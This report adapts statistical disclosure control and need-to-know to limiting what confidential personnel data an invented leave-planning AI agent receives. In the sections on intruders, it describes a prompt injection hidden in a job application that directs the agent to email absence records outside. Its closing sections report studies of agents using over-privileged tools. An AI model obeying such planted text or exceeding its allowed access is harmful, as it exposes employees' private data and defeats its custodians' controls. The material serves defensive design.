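# Using statistical disclosure control to decide what confidential information an AI agent receives

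## What disclosure control is and how it applies to an agent's context

Statistical disclosure control is a set of methods for releasing useful data while limiting what anyone can learn about a particular person or organisation. National statistical offices, the public bodies that run censuses and surveys, developed these methods because they have to publish figures based on answers about income, health or sales that people and companies gave on a promise of confidentiality. Some offices call the work disclosure limitation or disclosure avoidance. *21st Century Statistical Disclosure Limitation* (Abowd and Hawes, 2023) traces its scientific treatment to the 1970s and to two statisticians, Ivan Fellegi and Tore Dalenius.

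A firm that uses an AI agent to work on confidential records faces a similar conflict. The agent needs information to do its job, but whatever it receives may reach people who should not have it. The firm therefore has to decide what to withhold and whether to provide the rest in exact, less precise or altered form. Disclosure control is a plausible guide because statisticians have worked on a similar problem for fifty years. However, no single published work appears to set out how to apply it to agents in full. Some steps are supported by experiments with agents, and others only by analogy.

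Here, an agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools and reading their results. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of research on privacy in such systems, describes a loop in which the model reasons about the goal, chooses an action, observes the outcome, and repeats until it has finished the task. The agent's context is everything the model can read while it works, including its instructions, documents, tool results, messages and any memory it retrieves from earlier sessions. The custodian is the person or body that holds the confidential data and decides what the agent receives. The data subject is the person or organisation that a piece of data is about. Organisations are included because a company's sales figures can need protection as much as a patient's diagnosis.

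### An invented example

Consider an invented firm with two sites, North and South. It runs a leave-planning agent, which arranges cover for absent staff and answers managers' questions. The personnel department is the custodian and the employees are the data subjects. Among the files that the department could give the agent is this count of staff on medical leave:

| Department | North | South | Total |
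|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| Engineering | 7 | 11 | 18 |
| Legal | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Site total | 20 | 28 | 48 |

The table contains no names and most of it looks harmless, but the cell for Legal at North can reveal why a particular person is absent. Legal has six staff there, and anyone who works at North can see who is away. If one of the six is away, a colleague who reads the figure 1 in that cell learns that the reason is medical.

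### What a statistical office protects against

The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), which several European statistical offices wrote for their own use, defines a disclosure as a person or organisation recognising or learning something new about another through released data. It distinguishes finding a person's record from learning a fact about a person, and its glossary adds a looser category for good guesses.

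Identity disclosure means finding out whom a record describes. Deleting the names from a file does not prevent it. Suppose a survey file has a row for a widowed vet, aged 34, in a small rural district. A neighbour who knows of only one such person can recognise the record as hers and read her income and everything else in the row. Age, occupation, marital status and district are quasi-identifiers here because together they single her out, though none of them names her. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978) warned that when each record has enough characteristics, some combinations are unique.

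Attribute disclosure means learning a fact about a person one already knows, and it does not require finding that person's record. In one example from the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, a table counts benefit recipients by county and race, and all 30 recipients in one county fall in the same column. Anyone who knows that a certain person there receives the benefit can read off that person's race. The Legal cell at North works in the same way, except that the colleague also has to see who is missing from the office. The Committee called this "internal" disclosure, in which members of a group combine a published figure with what they know about themselves and each other. The employee on medical leave can do this too, deducing from the 1 that any other absence in the Legal team at North has some other cause.

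Inferential disclosure happens when data let someone guess a fact about a person with greater confidence. Hundepool and colleagues give the example of data showing that income is closely related to the price people paid for their homes. House prices are often public, so a stranger could use the relation to estimate a particular householder's income. A simple count can have a similar effect. In one table from the 1978 report, 230 of a county's 260 beneficiaries have monthly incomes above $2,000, so a reader with no other information would estimate about an 88 per cent chance that a given beneficiary there has an income that high.

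### Dalenius's definition of 1977

Dalenius proposed a definition that covers all of these cases, and the Committee reprinted it with only small changes in wording. In this definition, an office releases statistics *S*, and *D*ₖ is the value of some characteristic *D* for a person or organisation *k*. The characteristic may be a yes-or-no property, such as being on medical leave, or an amount, such as a salary. A disclosure has taken place if *S* makes it possible to determine *D*ₖ more accurately than without *S*.

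The definition turns on a comparison. Dalenius's framework also includes a term *E* for data from outside the survey, and with it one can write the condition as:

error in *D*ₖ given *S* and *E* < error in *D*ₖ given *E* alone

For the colleague in Legal, *E* includes having seen the empty desk. Before reading the table, the colleague might have put the absence down to a holiday, a training course or an illness. After reading it, the colleague can rule out everything except illness or another medical cause. A reader in another country who knows nobody at the firm learns much less from the same cell. How much a release discloses therefore depends on what the reader already knows.

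The definition also applies when the office did not survey the person *k* or the survey did not measure *D*. For example, a study of one group of employees could disclose something about a colleague outside the group, and a table of absences could disclose a fact that none of its columns records.

This definition is too broad to work as a prohibition, and the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology did not offer it as one. It warned that requiring zero risk in this sense would end a large proportion of the releases agencies were then making. Later writers nevertheless drew a strict goal from Dalenius's work: no one should be able to learn anything about an individual from a database that they could not learn without it. Dwork and Naor's *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* proves that no useful database can meet a natural formal version of that goal,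 because an adversary may hold side information, as in the empty desk example.

In practice, offices set a maximum risk that they will tolerate and look for the most useful release below it. Abowd and Hawes point out that every statistic from a confidential source adds some risk, and that most traditional methods cannot add up the risks across releases. When the U.S. Census Bureau simulated an attack on its own published tables from the 2010 census, it could rebuild the underlying individual records, with no errors in more than 65 per cent of census blocks. The rules at the time had treated the tables as safe to publish but the records as unfit for release. Risk can accumulate in the same way when an agent receives new files every week and answers questions every day.

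### Controlling what goes in and what comes out

An office can apply its controls at two points. Input control changes the data before an analyst receives them. Output control lets the analyst work on detailed data and examines the results before they leave. Research data centres rely heavily on output control: approved researchers analyse sensitive records in a secure setting, and staff check each table or model for confidential facts before releasing it. (Statisticians also use "input" and "output" more narrowly, for whether they add random error to the original records or to the finished table.)

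For an agent, input control governs what enters the context, and output control governs what the agent writes, sends and does. The personnel department could delete the reasons for absence from the leave records before the agent sees them, or it could leave the reasons in and inspect every answer. Deleting the reasons prevents the agent from copying them out, though it may still be able to infer them. Inspecting the answers keeps the reasons available for tasks that need them, but the department then has to catch every way the agent might disclose them.

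Disclosure control methods fall into three families. Suppression withholds a value, field or record and leaves the rest unchanged. Coarsening gives a true but less detailed value, such as an age band instead of an age. Perturbation deliberately introduces errors by changing values at random, which can mean adding noise, swapping values between records or producing synthetic data.

Statistical offices disagree about whether those errors are acceptable. The 2020 American census used noise designed to satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect in June of that year, forbids such "noise infusion" in the statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It makes coarsening the preferred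 method and suppression a last resort. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers record swapping and synthetic data, and the order responds to concerns that noise had made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. The order does not bind a firm deciding what to give its own agent, but accuracy still matters there because an agent may act on a false value that would only slightly misinform a reader of statistics.

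### Why giving data to an agent counts as a release

The argument for borrowing these methods starts from how broadly statisticians use the word "release". The glossary that Hundepool and colleagues reproduce defines dissemination as supplying data in any form, including by telephone. A release does not need a large audience. By this usage, the personnel department releases the leave table when it places the table in the agent's context, even if no person has read it yet.

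This matters in practice because an agent can pass on what it can read. The leave-planning agent could repeat a reason for absence in reply to a manager. It could reveal the reason through an action, such as booking a temporary lawyer under the calendar heading "medical cover". It could also store the reason in its memory and might repeat it weeks later to somebody else, or it could pass the reason to a tool, such as the booking form of an outside staffing company. There is direct evidence for this part of the argument. Lahjouji and Colaco review research in which attackers extracted what agents had stored in memory, and research in which hostile text in a document or tool hijacked an agent into sending out data it had seen.

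The argument also assumes that the custodian has only weak control over the data once they are in the context. When language models only answered questions, a filter on the final answer could enforce a privacy rule. Lahjouji and Colaco argue that agents remove this single checkpoint, because sensitive values pass through queries, intermediate results and stored notes before there is an answer to filter. Agents also lack the safeguards that apply to human researchers, who typically sign an agreement to use confidential files and face penalties for misuse, from loss of access to forfeiture of a deposit. A firm can impose such terms on its employees and software suppliers, but the threat of losing a deposit does not restrain a model.

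The premise most open to challenge is that placing data in an agent's context is like publishing it. A firm could run its agent in a closed environment, record every tool call and check everything that leaves. It would then resemble a research data centre more than a publisher, and could reasonably give the agent more detail. Statistical offices similarly protect records severely when anyone may download them, but allow more detail where legal restrictions govern access. Placing data in a context is best thought of as a release whose breadth depends on how well the custodian controls the ways data can leave.

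The statistical reasoning applies unchanged to the harm an agent's answers can do to a data subject, because the people who receive those answers have knowledge of their own. A manager who hears from the agent that one person in Legal at North is on medical leave is in the same position as a colleague who reads the table, and Dalenius's comparison gives the same result for both.

If these premises hold, the custodian has the same problem as a statistical office and some reason to try its methods, but the premises do not establish that the methods will work as well for agents. The evidence from agents concerns leakage. The claim that suppression, coarsening or perturbation would reduce that leakage and still leave an agent able to do its job is so far an inference from their record in statistics. The literatures on agent privacy and disclosure control have had little contact. Lahjouji and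 Colaco say that work on agent privacy draws on older ideas, including data minimisation, access control and differential privacy, but they do not mention the traditional methods of statistical offices among them. They also caution that these older ideas suited stored data and one-time releases, whereas an agent interacts with live data over many steps.

### Where the analogy strains

A census table describes groups, while an agent often has to act on one person. International guidelines that Hundepool and colleagues summarise distinguish statistical use, which derives information about a group, from administrative use, which derives information about a particular person in order to make a decision that may help or harm that person. Under these guidelines, statistical offices should supply detailed records only for statistical use, and should refuse even a lawful request, such as a court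 order, if its purpose is administrative.

Arranging cover is an administrative use of the data. To replace the absent lawyer at North, the agent must know which lawyer is away and until when. A count wouldn't identify the lawyer, and a randomly altered return date would be worse than no date. The custodian therefore no longer needs to prevent identity disclosure to the agent, but it can still protect the rest of the record. For example, the department can supply the dates of the absence and withhold the reason. The agent also does some statistical work, such as when a manager asks how many people Sales will be short of next month. That answer concerns a group, so the office's methods apply with little adjustment.

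Free text is harder to protect. Dalenius's framework assumes that each item of data identifies someone, places them in a category or reports something about them, and an office can blank or band an item because it knows which of these the item does. But much of an agent's context consists of emails, chat messages and meeting notes. A colleague's message might ask who can take Friday's hearing, since the usual lawyer is back at the clinic. That sentence contains a clue to identity, a date and a medical fact, with no column to delete. Lahjouji and Colaco note that the contents of such documents are themselves the sensitive material, and that files usually carry no access rules of their own, so an agent can read in full any file it can open. The custodian has to find the confidential facts before applying any method of disclosure control, and a rule such as "withhold every count below five"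 doesn't identify them.

The agent can also draw inferences itself. Statistical offices mostly don't try to prevent inferential disclosure, and Hundepool and colleagues give two reasons. Statistics exist so that people can discover relations between variables, so an office that treated every inference as a disclosure could publish nothing. Relations that hold across a population are also often poor predictors for one individual. Neither reason applies well to the personnel department's leave-planning agent. Its job is to fill gaps in a rota, which doesn't require discovering what predicts illness. It may also see a single employee's calendar, messages and past requests together, which tell it more about that person than population averages would.

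In statistics, a person who tries to infer confidential information from released data is called an intruder. *Glossary on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Elliot, Hundepool and colleagues, 2009) describes the intruder as a data user with a motive, such as embarrassing the statistical office or learning something profitable about somebody. An intruder has to obtain the released data, find other data to match with it and do the analysis. An agent may already have all the material in its context, and an ordinary question can be enough to prompt it to make an inference. Suppose the department has removed every reason for absence, but the agent can still read that a lawyer at North has been away every third Tuesday, has asked for a parking space near the door and has handed over all hearings until June. If a manager asks whether to plan for a longer absence, the agent may try to help by including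 a guess about the lawyer's health in its answer.

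## Describing the release: recipients, channels and possible intruders

Before a custodian edits any data, it should write down who will receive them, how they could spread further, and who might try to learn a protected fact from them. The custodian can't judge a file without this information, because the same figure can disclose more to some readers than to others, as the Legal cell at North does. *Anonymisation Decision-making Framework* (Mackey, Elliot and O'Hara, 2016) notes that confidentiality research looked for many years almost exclusively at the data themselves. It recommends assessing the "data situation", meaning the data together with the environment they will enter.

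The practice of writing such a description comes from statistics, and nobody appears to have tested whether it reduces leakage from agents. The list of channels is better supported because it comes from research on agents.

### Who receives the data

A statistical office that gives researchers access to its records has two flows of information to protect. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) describes one from the data to a vetted researcher and another from the finished outputs to the public. An agent's data can reach more kinds of recipient, some of them while the agent is still working.

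If the firm uses a model through an outside company's service, that company receives everything in the context. *The Controls That Let You Work*, a book chapter on using AI in official statistics, compares the service to a researcher who has signed no confidentiality agreement. The custodian therefore needs to know how long the provider keeps inputs, whether it trains future models on them, and which country's law applies to its servers. Running the model on the firm's own computers removes this recipient only if the software makes no outside connections. The chapter describes a researcher whose supposedly offline model stopped working when the network failed, because it had been fetching a configuration file from a remote site. No data leaked, but the researcher had not known about the connection.

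Recipients include any tools and other agents to which the agent sends information. The leave-planning agent might enter a request in a staffing company's booking form or negotiate dates with that company's own scheduling agent. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that when two agents belong to different organisations, each organisation sees only its own side of the exchange. The firm could record the messages its agent sent, but not what happened to them afterwards.

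The managers who ask questions are the most obvious recipients. Others may read the same information later, such as a technician who opens the logs to trace a fault, or a manager whose question leads the agent to retrieve a note it stored for someone else. Stored notes need particular care because none of the controls that Lahjouji and Colaco surveyed can delete or revoke data already written to an agent's memory.

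### How data can leave

Lahjouji and Colaco identify six channels through which an agent can leak what it has read. The examples here are invented.

| Channel | What the leave-planning agent could disclose |
|---|---|
| Queries it writes | A search of the personnel files for "phased return, Legal, North" |
| Results it retrieves | Complete absence records, when the task needed only the dates |
| Arguments it passes to tools | "Sick leave, about three months" in the notes on a booking form |
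| Messages to other agents | An explanation of why a lawyer's return date is uncertain |
| Notes it writes to memory | A reminder to give a named lawyer no early hearings until June |
| Its final answer | "One person in Legal at North is on medical leave" |

A query can disclose something even when it finds no records. Anyone who reads the search for a phased return can infer that the agent had a reason to look for one. Database column names can also disclose information, since a column called "surgery date" shows what the firm records about its staff. Measured exposure is much higher in experiments that count these internal channels than in those that count only answers.

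Disclosures that are harmless separately can also be harmful in combination. Suppose the agent tells a manager on Monday that a particular lawyer will be away until June, and on Thursday that every absence at North longer than a month is medical. Neither answer gives the reason for the lawyer's absence, but together they reveal that it is medical. Lahjouji and Colaco call this compositional leakage and count it among the risks that existing controls cover least well. The custodian should therefore note which people can see more than one channel, such as a manager who reads both the agent's answers and the shared calendar.

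### Writing a disclosure scenario

A disclosure scenario describes how a particular intruder could learn a protected fact. *Building disclosure scenarios* (2020), guidance from the UK Anonymisation Network (UKAN), builds on a scheme that Elliot and Dale published in 1999. The custodian asks who the intruder might be, what they want, and what skills, resources and other data they have. The custodian then uses the answers to list the key variables, which are the details an intruder probably already knows and could match against the released data.

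Each answer involves judgement. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, list the choices an analyst has to make, including the intruder's motive, prior knowledge and time, what similar results the office will publish later, and whether the intruder can try more than once. They conclude that a risk calculated from such choices is not objective, however precisely it is stated. They also warn that the worst cases used to compare methods in research papers may be irrelevant in practice. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down so that colleagues can challenge them.

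British data protection guidance is a starting point for deciding how capable an intruder to assume. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) treats identifiability as a spectrum. Its guidance *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, which is under review after a 2025 change in the law, considers the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. The ICO also recommends imagining a "motivated intruder". The law firm Boyes Turner's *Data anonymisation ICO's latest compliance guidance* describes this person as reasonably competent, with resources such as the internet, and willing to question people who know the individual. At the invented firm, the intruder might also question the agent or ask a manager to do so.

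The statistical scheme needs some additions for agents. Lahjouji and Colaco classify adversaries by intent, position and what they can observe. An adversary may be merely curious or may actively try to extract data. They may be an outsider, an employee with too much access, or the operator of a tool that the agent calls. They may see only the final answer or also the steps that led to it. An adversary can also plant instructions in a document the agent will read (prompt injection) to make it release more, whereas a reader of census tables has no comparable way to influence the statistical office.

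In one scenario for the leave-planning agent, a lawyer at North wonders why a teammate is away. The lawyer knows who is away and since when, can see the shared calendar, and might learn the reason from a careless entry or from the count of medical absences. The key variables are the department, the site and the dates.

In the other, a stranger applies for a temporary post and hides an instruction in the application telling the agent to email the current absence list to an outside address. The stranger doesn't need to know anything about the employees, so there are no key variables to list. The personnel department has to study the detail in the data to assess the lawyer's chances, but the stranger's chances depend much more on whether an agent that reads incoming applications can also send email outside the firm.

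### The Five Safes

Scenarios describe how a release could go wrong, but a custodian also needs to check that it has considered the whole arrangement. To do this, many statistical offices use the Five Safes, a set of questions about projects, people, settings, data and outputs. According to Green and Ritchie, the framework began with a 2003 proposal to the board of the UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) for a virtual centre where academics could analyse sensitive records. It had four parts at first, and by 2008 the ONS had added "safe data" so that the framework could also describe files that anyone may download.

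The middle column of this table paraphrases Green and Ritchie's questions, and the last column adapts them to the agent.

| Element | Question about a researcher's access | Question about the leave-planning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | Does arranging cover justify using these personnel records? |
| People | How far can we trust the users? | How far can we trust the managers, technicians and provider, and how reliably does the model follow instructions about confidentiality? |
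| Settings | How much protection does the environment give? | Where does the model run, which tools can it call, and who keeps the logs? |
| Data | Is the level of detail appropriate? | Do the files that the agent can open contain more detail than the task needs? |
| Outputs | Could the results breach confidentiality? | Could an answer, tool call, message or stored note disclose a protected fact? |

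The word "safe" is misleading, because each element is a scale and strong controls on one can make up for weak controls on another. For example, an office that admits only trained researchers to an isolated system and reviews every result may need to do little more to the data than remove names. Green and Ritchie report Ritchie's earlier suggestion, which he did not offer as a rule, to settle the other four elements first and then adjust the level of detail in the data to suit them. This supports describing the release before editing the data.

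A firm can't always copy the secure settings that statisticians rely on. ONS's *The ‘Five Safes’* (2017) describes a secure laboratory where researchers had no access to email, the internet or printers. The leave-planning agent, however, would be of little use without a calendar and a booking form. Since the firm has to leave these channels open, it needs stronger protection in the data it supplies or stronger checks on what the agent sends.

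The framework may also not suit this use at all. Green and Ritchie confine their discussion to research because operational uses, such as designing personnel systems, present different challenges. That would exclude arranging cover, though they know of organisations that have applied the framework to personnel systems. They also report a debate about whether AI belongs under people, settings or outputs. An agent could go under all three, since it handles data as a user would, forms part of the technical environment and produces results. One review they cite concluded that the existing five elements can accommodate AI models, but models used for research raise fewer of these difficulties than an agent that acts on its own.

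### An agent that chooses its own steps

*Agentic AI Security Considerations*, an appendix to the book that contains *The Controls That Let You Work*, objects more directly that the Five Safes assume a pipeline whose designer has specified every step, such as a program that reads survey responses, classifies them and saves the results. An agent decides as it works which documents to read, which tools to call and what to write, so the custodian can't describe the release by listing the steps in advance.

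The ONS devised the framework to manage access for researchers in a secure data centre, who also choose their analyses as they go. The framework did not have to predict each step because researchers could not take results away until staff had checked them. The leave-planning agent, however, can submit a booking form halfway through a task. Its freedom to choose steps is much more dangerous when those steps can send data outside the firm before anyone has reviewed the data.

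The question about projects still applies, because the firm still sets the task and can decide whether it justifies using the data. The question about data also applies, provided the custodian considers every file the agent could open, not just those it will probably need. The question about people still applies to the managers, technicians and provider, but agreements and penalties do not bind the model itself. The questions about settings and outputs need the most revision. The custodian has to describe the setting in terms of the agent's tools and permissions, and treat every tool call that leaves the firm as an output.

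The appendix recommends four controls that are already available: narrow permissions for tools, a record of every action, human approval for actions with serious consequences, and checks on where models and software come from. A full record of the agent's inputs and outputs is another copy of the personnel files, so the appendix's claim that keeping a record has no downside is too optimistic for confidential data. Lahjouji and Colaco include logging systems among the places where an adversary could read data that never appear in an answer. The firm should keep logs, but it should list their readers as recipients and decide when to delete the logs.

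### How research environments treat AI in 2026

Some custodians of sensitive research data have decided not to risk using outside models. UK LLC, the UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration, holds data from long-running population studies in a trusted research environment, the British term for a research data centre. In December 2025 it allowed researchers to bring in AI models if it approved their application, but not to take any model out. By May 2026 it had also banned bringing in models that were already trained or partly trained, and it still banned taking models out. Researchers may still use AI methods inside the environment with scientific and ethical approval. The rule appears to exclude an agent like the leave planner, because it runs on a model that has already been trained.

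UK LLC's reason for the export ban applies only partly to agents. It is concerned that a model trained on participants' records may retain some of that information in its weights, the numbers it learns during training. Reading a file in context does not change a model's weights, but the concern would apply if the provider later trained a model on the firm's prompts, which is another reason to check the provider's terms.

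UK LLC also limits the data that human researchers see, even though they are accredited and two teams check the statistical results. According to its *The Five Safes Framework*, UK LLC removes direct identifiers and free-text fields that could contain personal details, and it identifies no area in England smaller than a region. Emails and meeting notes are free text of this kind, so a firm that lets an agent read them is giving it a type of data that UK LLC withholds from accredited researchers.

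Other research environments are developing ways to assess models for release. In *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues (2026) make 28 recommendations covering a project from design to the model's release, and assign each to a responsible role. They also propose sorting projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how severe the resulting leak could be. An earlier poster on the framework, *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025), suggests that trusted users could query riskier models through a controlled system without receiving the models themselves.

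RELEASE-AI concerns models trained on sensitive data, so its tiers apply to an agent's context only by analogy. The two measures are still useful for ranking scenarios. A curious colleague at North is quite likely to look for an explanation, but would probably learn about only one person. A stranger's planted instruction may be less likely, but could expose every absence record the agent can open. Ranking by likelihood alone would put the colleague first and could leave no protection against the more serious leak.

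The two judgements also call for different expertise. *Statistical disclosure risk*, an older paper that separates the potential for disclosure from the harm it would do, argues that statistical science is better suited to assessing the potential than the harm. The personnel department can ask an analyst how easily someone could infer a reason for absence, but it should consult employees about how much harm the disclosure would cause.

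### The description for the leave-planning agent

The personnel department can now complete its description of the release. The purpose is to arrange cover and answer managers' questions about staffing. The protected fact is the reason for an employee's absence, including whether it is medical. The department then records what each recipient or possible intruder could receive and learn if the agent received the unedited files.

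| Recipient or intruder | What could reach them | What they may already know | What they could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Everything in the context | Little about individual employees | Names, dates and reasons for absence |
| Staffing company | Booking forms and messages to its agent | Which posts the firm has filled before | Why a particular post needs cover |
| Managers | Answers, calendar entries and stored notes | Who is away, and office conversation | The reason for an absence |
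| Colleagues at the same site | Calendar entries and what managers repeat | Who is away and since when | The reason for an absence |
| Technicians | Logs of queries, results and tool calls | The names and roles of many staff | Reasons for absence across the firm |
| Stranger who plants an instruction | Anything the agent can send outside | Possibly nothing | Any record the agent can open |

The description should also cover what happens when something goes wrong. Under US Department of Energy (DOE) guidance, teams preparing to test AI workflows may not proceed until they have named the person who will approve particular actions, decided how they will stop the system, and identified whom they will contact after an incident. In the leave-planning example, the department might require one of its own staff to approve each booking form before the agent submits it. That person would need to read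 the notes field as well as the dates, since a reason for absence is most likely to appear there.

The department will have to revise the description whenever the agent gains a tool, a data source or a new group of users. If the firm lets the agent email outside addresses, for example, the stranger's planted instruction becomes much easier to carry out, even though the personnel files have not changed.

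## Need-to-know: deciding which information the task requires

Need-to-know is the rule that a recipient gets information only if an assigned task requires it. Once the personnel department has described the release, it can apply this rule by checking whether the agent's task requires each item in its files. The rule is a good first filter because the department doesn't have to coarsen or alter a field that the agent never receives. It is also an alternative to disclosure control, since a custodian that knew exactly what each task requires might see little reason to alter anything it hands over.

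### How need-to-know differs from related rules

Need-to-know is narrower than clearance, which means trusting someone in general with a class of material. A personnel officer may have clearance to read medical notes and still have no reason to open a particular colleague's file. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a 2004 proposal for US intelligence agencies that charged even cleared staff for access, in units of risk. One unit was the risk of an average person with Secret clearance having access to one document for one day, so each further document added to the charge. By the same reasoning, vetting a model provider does not give a firm grounds to send it every file.

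Under the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in a 1975 paper on computer security, a program or user should have only the privileges necessary to complete its job. These privileges include the power to act, such as by submitting a booking form or deleting a calendar entry, as well as access to information. If the leave-planning agent read only absence dates, it would satisfy need-to-know, but it would violate least privilege if it could cancel anybody's leave.

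Under contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists five parameters that describe a flow: the data subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of data and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes). When a lawyer gives the personnel department a doctor's note to claim sick pay, all five fit the usual norms. If the department forwards the note to a staffing company, the recipient and the terms change, and the flow is improper. The note might help the company decide how long a contract to offer, but usefulness to a task does not make a flow appropriate.

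Information-flow control attaches labels to data and keeps them attached as a system copies and combines the data. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it. Labels can enforce this difference. The department could label every reason for absence "medical", have the system give the same label to any text the agent derives from one, and set the booking form to reject text with that label. This would help when a task requires the reason, but it would not stop the agent from inferring an illness from harmless-looking data. If the agent guesses an illness from dates labelled "scheduling", the guess carries only the scheduling label, and the form would accept it.

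### Narrowing permissions to one task

Many firms give an agent the same fixed credentials as an employee, which cover everything the role might need. To apply need-to-know, a custodian has to narrow these credentials, and can do so at four levels.

The coarsest way to limit access is by tool. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) propose permissions that last only as long as the current task. A language model drafts them from the user's request and other context, and a checker with fixed rules validates them before any action takes effect. Under this system, the leave-planning agent could read Legal's absence dates while arranging cover for Legal, then lose access afterwards.

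The custodian can also restrict a tool's arguments, the values that the agent fills in when it calls the tool. *TraceGrant* (2026) separates arguments that determine the object or scope of an action from those that carry content. The booking form's fields for the staffing company, post and dates set the scope, and its notes field carries content. Fixing the scope stops an attacker from redirecting the form to another company. But a reason for absence would most likely appear in the notes, so the department also has to control the content to keep that reason confidential.

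Limiting the data that a tool returns comes closest to disclosure control. The department could build a tool that returns only the post, the first day of absence and the expected return date, instead of letting the agent search complete absence records.

The last level is delegation, when the agent passes part of the job to another agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, recommends tracking authority separately from information. One graph records who holds authority and who passed it on, and the other records where content came from and where it can go. Zhou and Zhang describe signed tokens that let an agent hand over some of its permissions but prevent the recipient from adding to them. Such a token would stop a booking agent from opening the personnel files, but it would not stop the leave planner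 from telling the booking agent why the lawyer was away.

### An evaluation of task-based permissions

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether a system can predict what a task requires. It uses 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task's label lists the minimum permissions it requires, from a set of 15 that includes reading a database and sending external email. Noyan weighted the riskiest permissions 3, the middle group 2 and the safest 1. An agent's exposure is the total weight of the permissions it holds, which is 31 for an agent with all 15.

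The system grants a permission only if it passes three checks. The first is a fixed limit for each department. The second is a classifier, a small language model trained on 500 of the tasks, that predicts the required permissions from the task description. The third is a short list of forbidden combinations, such as reading a database and making web requests, with exceptions for departments that need both.

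On the 100 tasks held back for testing, the department limits alone removed 27.9 per cent of the exposure, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4 per cent. This suggests that a rule based on someone's job leaves most unnecessary access in place, and that the task is a much better guide to what information is needed.

The measure has a serious weakness, which Noyan acknowledges. It counts every permission removed, including those the task required, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 per cent. With the classifier alone, 21 per cent of tasks lost at least one necessary permission, and 23 per cent did when the department limits also applied. Noyan also tested a larger commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the classifier. It wrongly withheld permissions in 11 per cent of tasks but granted unnecessary ones in 42 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the small model.

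Before the experiments, Noyan decided that the system should be used to block actions only if fewer than 10 per cent of tasks lost a necessary permission and precision (the share of granted permissions that were correct, averaged over the 15 types) was at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. The tasks and the company policy were also synthetic, and real requests are likely to be vaguer. The 84.4 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that most standing access is unnecessary for any one task, but not that a classifier can already identify the necessary access reliably.

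The remaining errors matter more for confidential data than one would expect from the averages. Permission to read the database alone accounted for 34 per cent of the weighted exposure that the classifier wrongly left in place. Noyan attributes this to the list of permissions rather than to the classifier, because the danger of reading a database depends on which data the agent reads, and one permission covered all the data. For the personnel department, permission to read the absence database would cover both the return date and the diagnosis. Noyan suggests splitting such permissions by the sensitivity of the data.

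Statisticians worry about facts that are harmless separately but harmful together, and the rules against forbidden combinations apply a similar concern to permissions. The rules added no protection while the classifier was working. When Noyan removed the classifier to simulate an attack that bypassed it, the rules cut the exposure of three departments by 11.5 to 13.6 per cent, but they also blocked between 6 and 31 per cent of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks used only one permission from a forbidden pair, but the rules blocked them because the department held both.

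### Whether agents choose the narrower tool

A custodian might be able to avoid all this if an agent given several tools reliably used the least intrusive one. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents do so. They wrote 544 scenarios, each with a task and six tools, three with limited privileges and three with broader ones. Any of the six could complete the task. To imitate everyday faults, the limited tools at first returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. They counted an agent as over-privileged if it used a broader tool within five turns while a limited one remained untried.

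Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. The worst, Qwen3-8B, did so in 64.9 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in 5 scenarios, but switched to a broader tool in 13 scenarios after trying one limited tool and in 35 after trying two.

The scenarios most relevant to confidentiality are the 99 in which the broader tool exposed more data than the task required. The over-privileged rate in these scenarios ranged from 1.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 54.5 per cent for Qwen3-8B. General safety training did not reliably reduce the over-privileged rate. One method sharply reduced two models' compliance with harmful requests, but the over-privileged rate fell only slightly for one model and rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent for the other.

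*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same scenarios, indicates that the original measure is too lenient. The measure does not count broader tools used after all three limited tools have failed once, even though each limited tool would have worked on a second attempt. Kimi K2.5 had a rate of 18.0 per cent by that measure, but it used a broader tool at some point in 87.3 per cent of scenarios. A low rate can also mean that an agent gave up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a broader tool, but it completed only 19.9 per cent of the tasks.

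The follow-up mainly tested a simple remedy, adding a label to each tool's description that gives its privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10. The labels reduced premature use of broader tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, and irrelevant labels in the same format did not. On most models, however, the agents tried the limited tools first but then used a broader one anyway. Combining the labels with an instruction to prefer minimal permissions and retry after errors worked better. For the model that did best, the share of tasks completed without any broader tool rose from 18.8 to 51.1 per cent.

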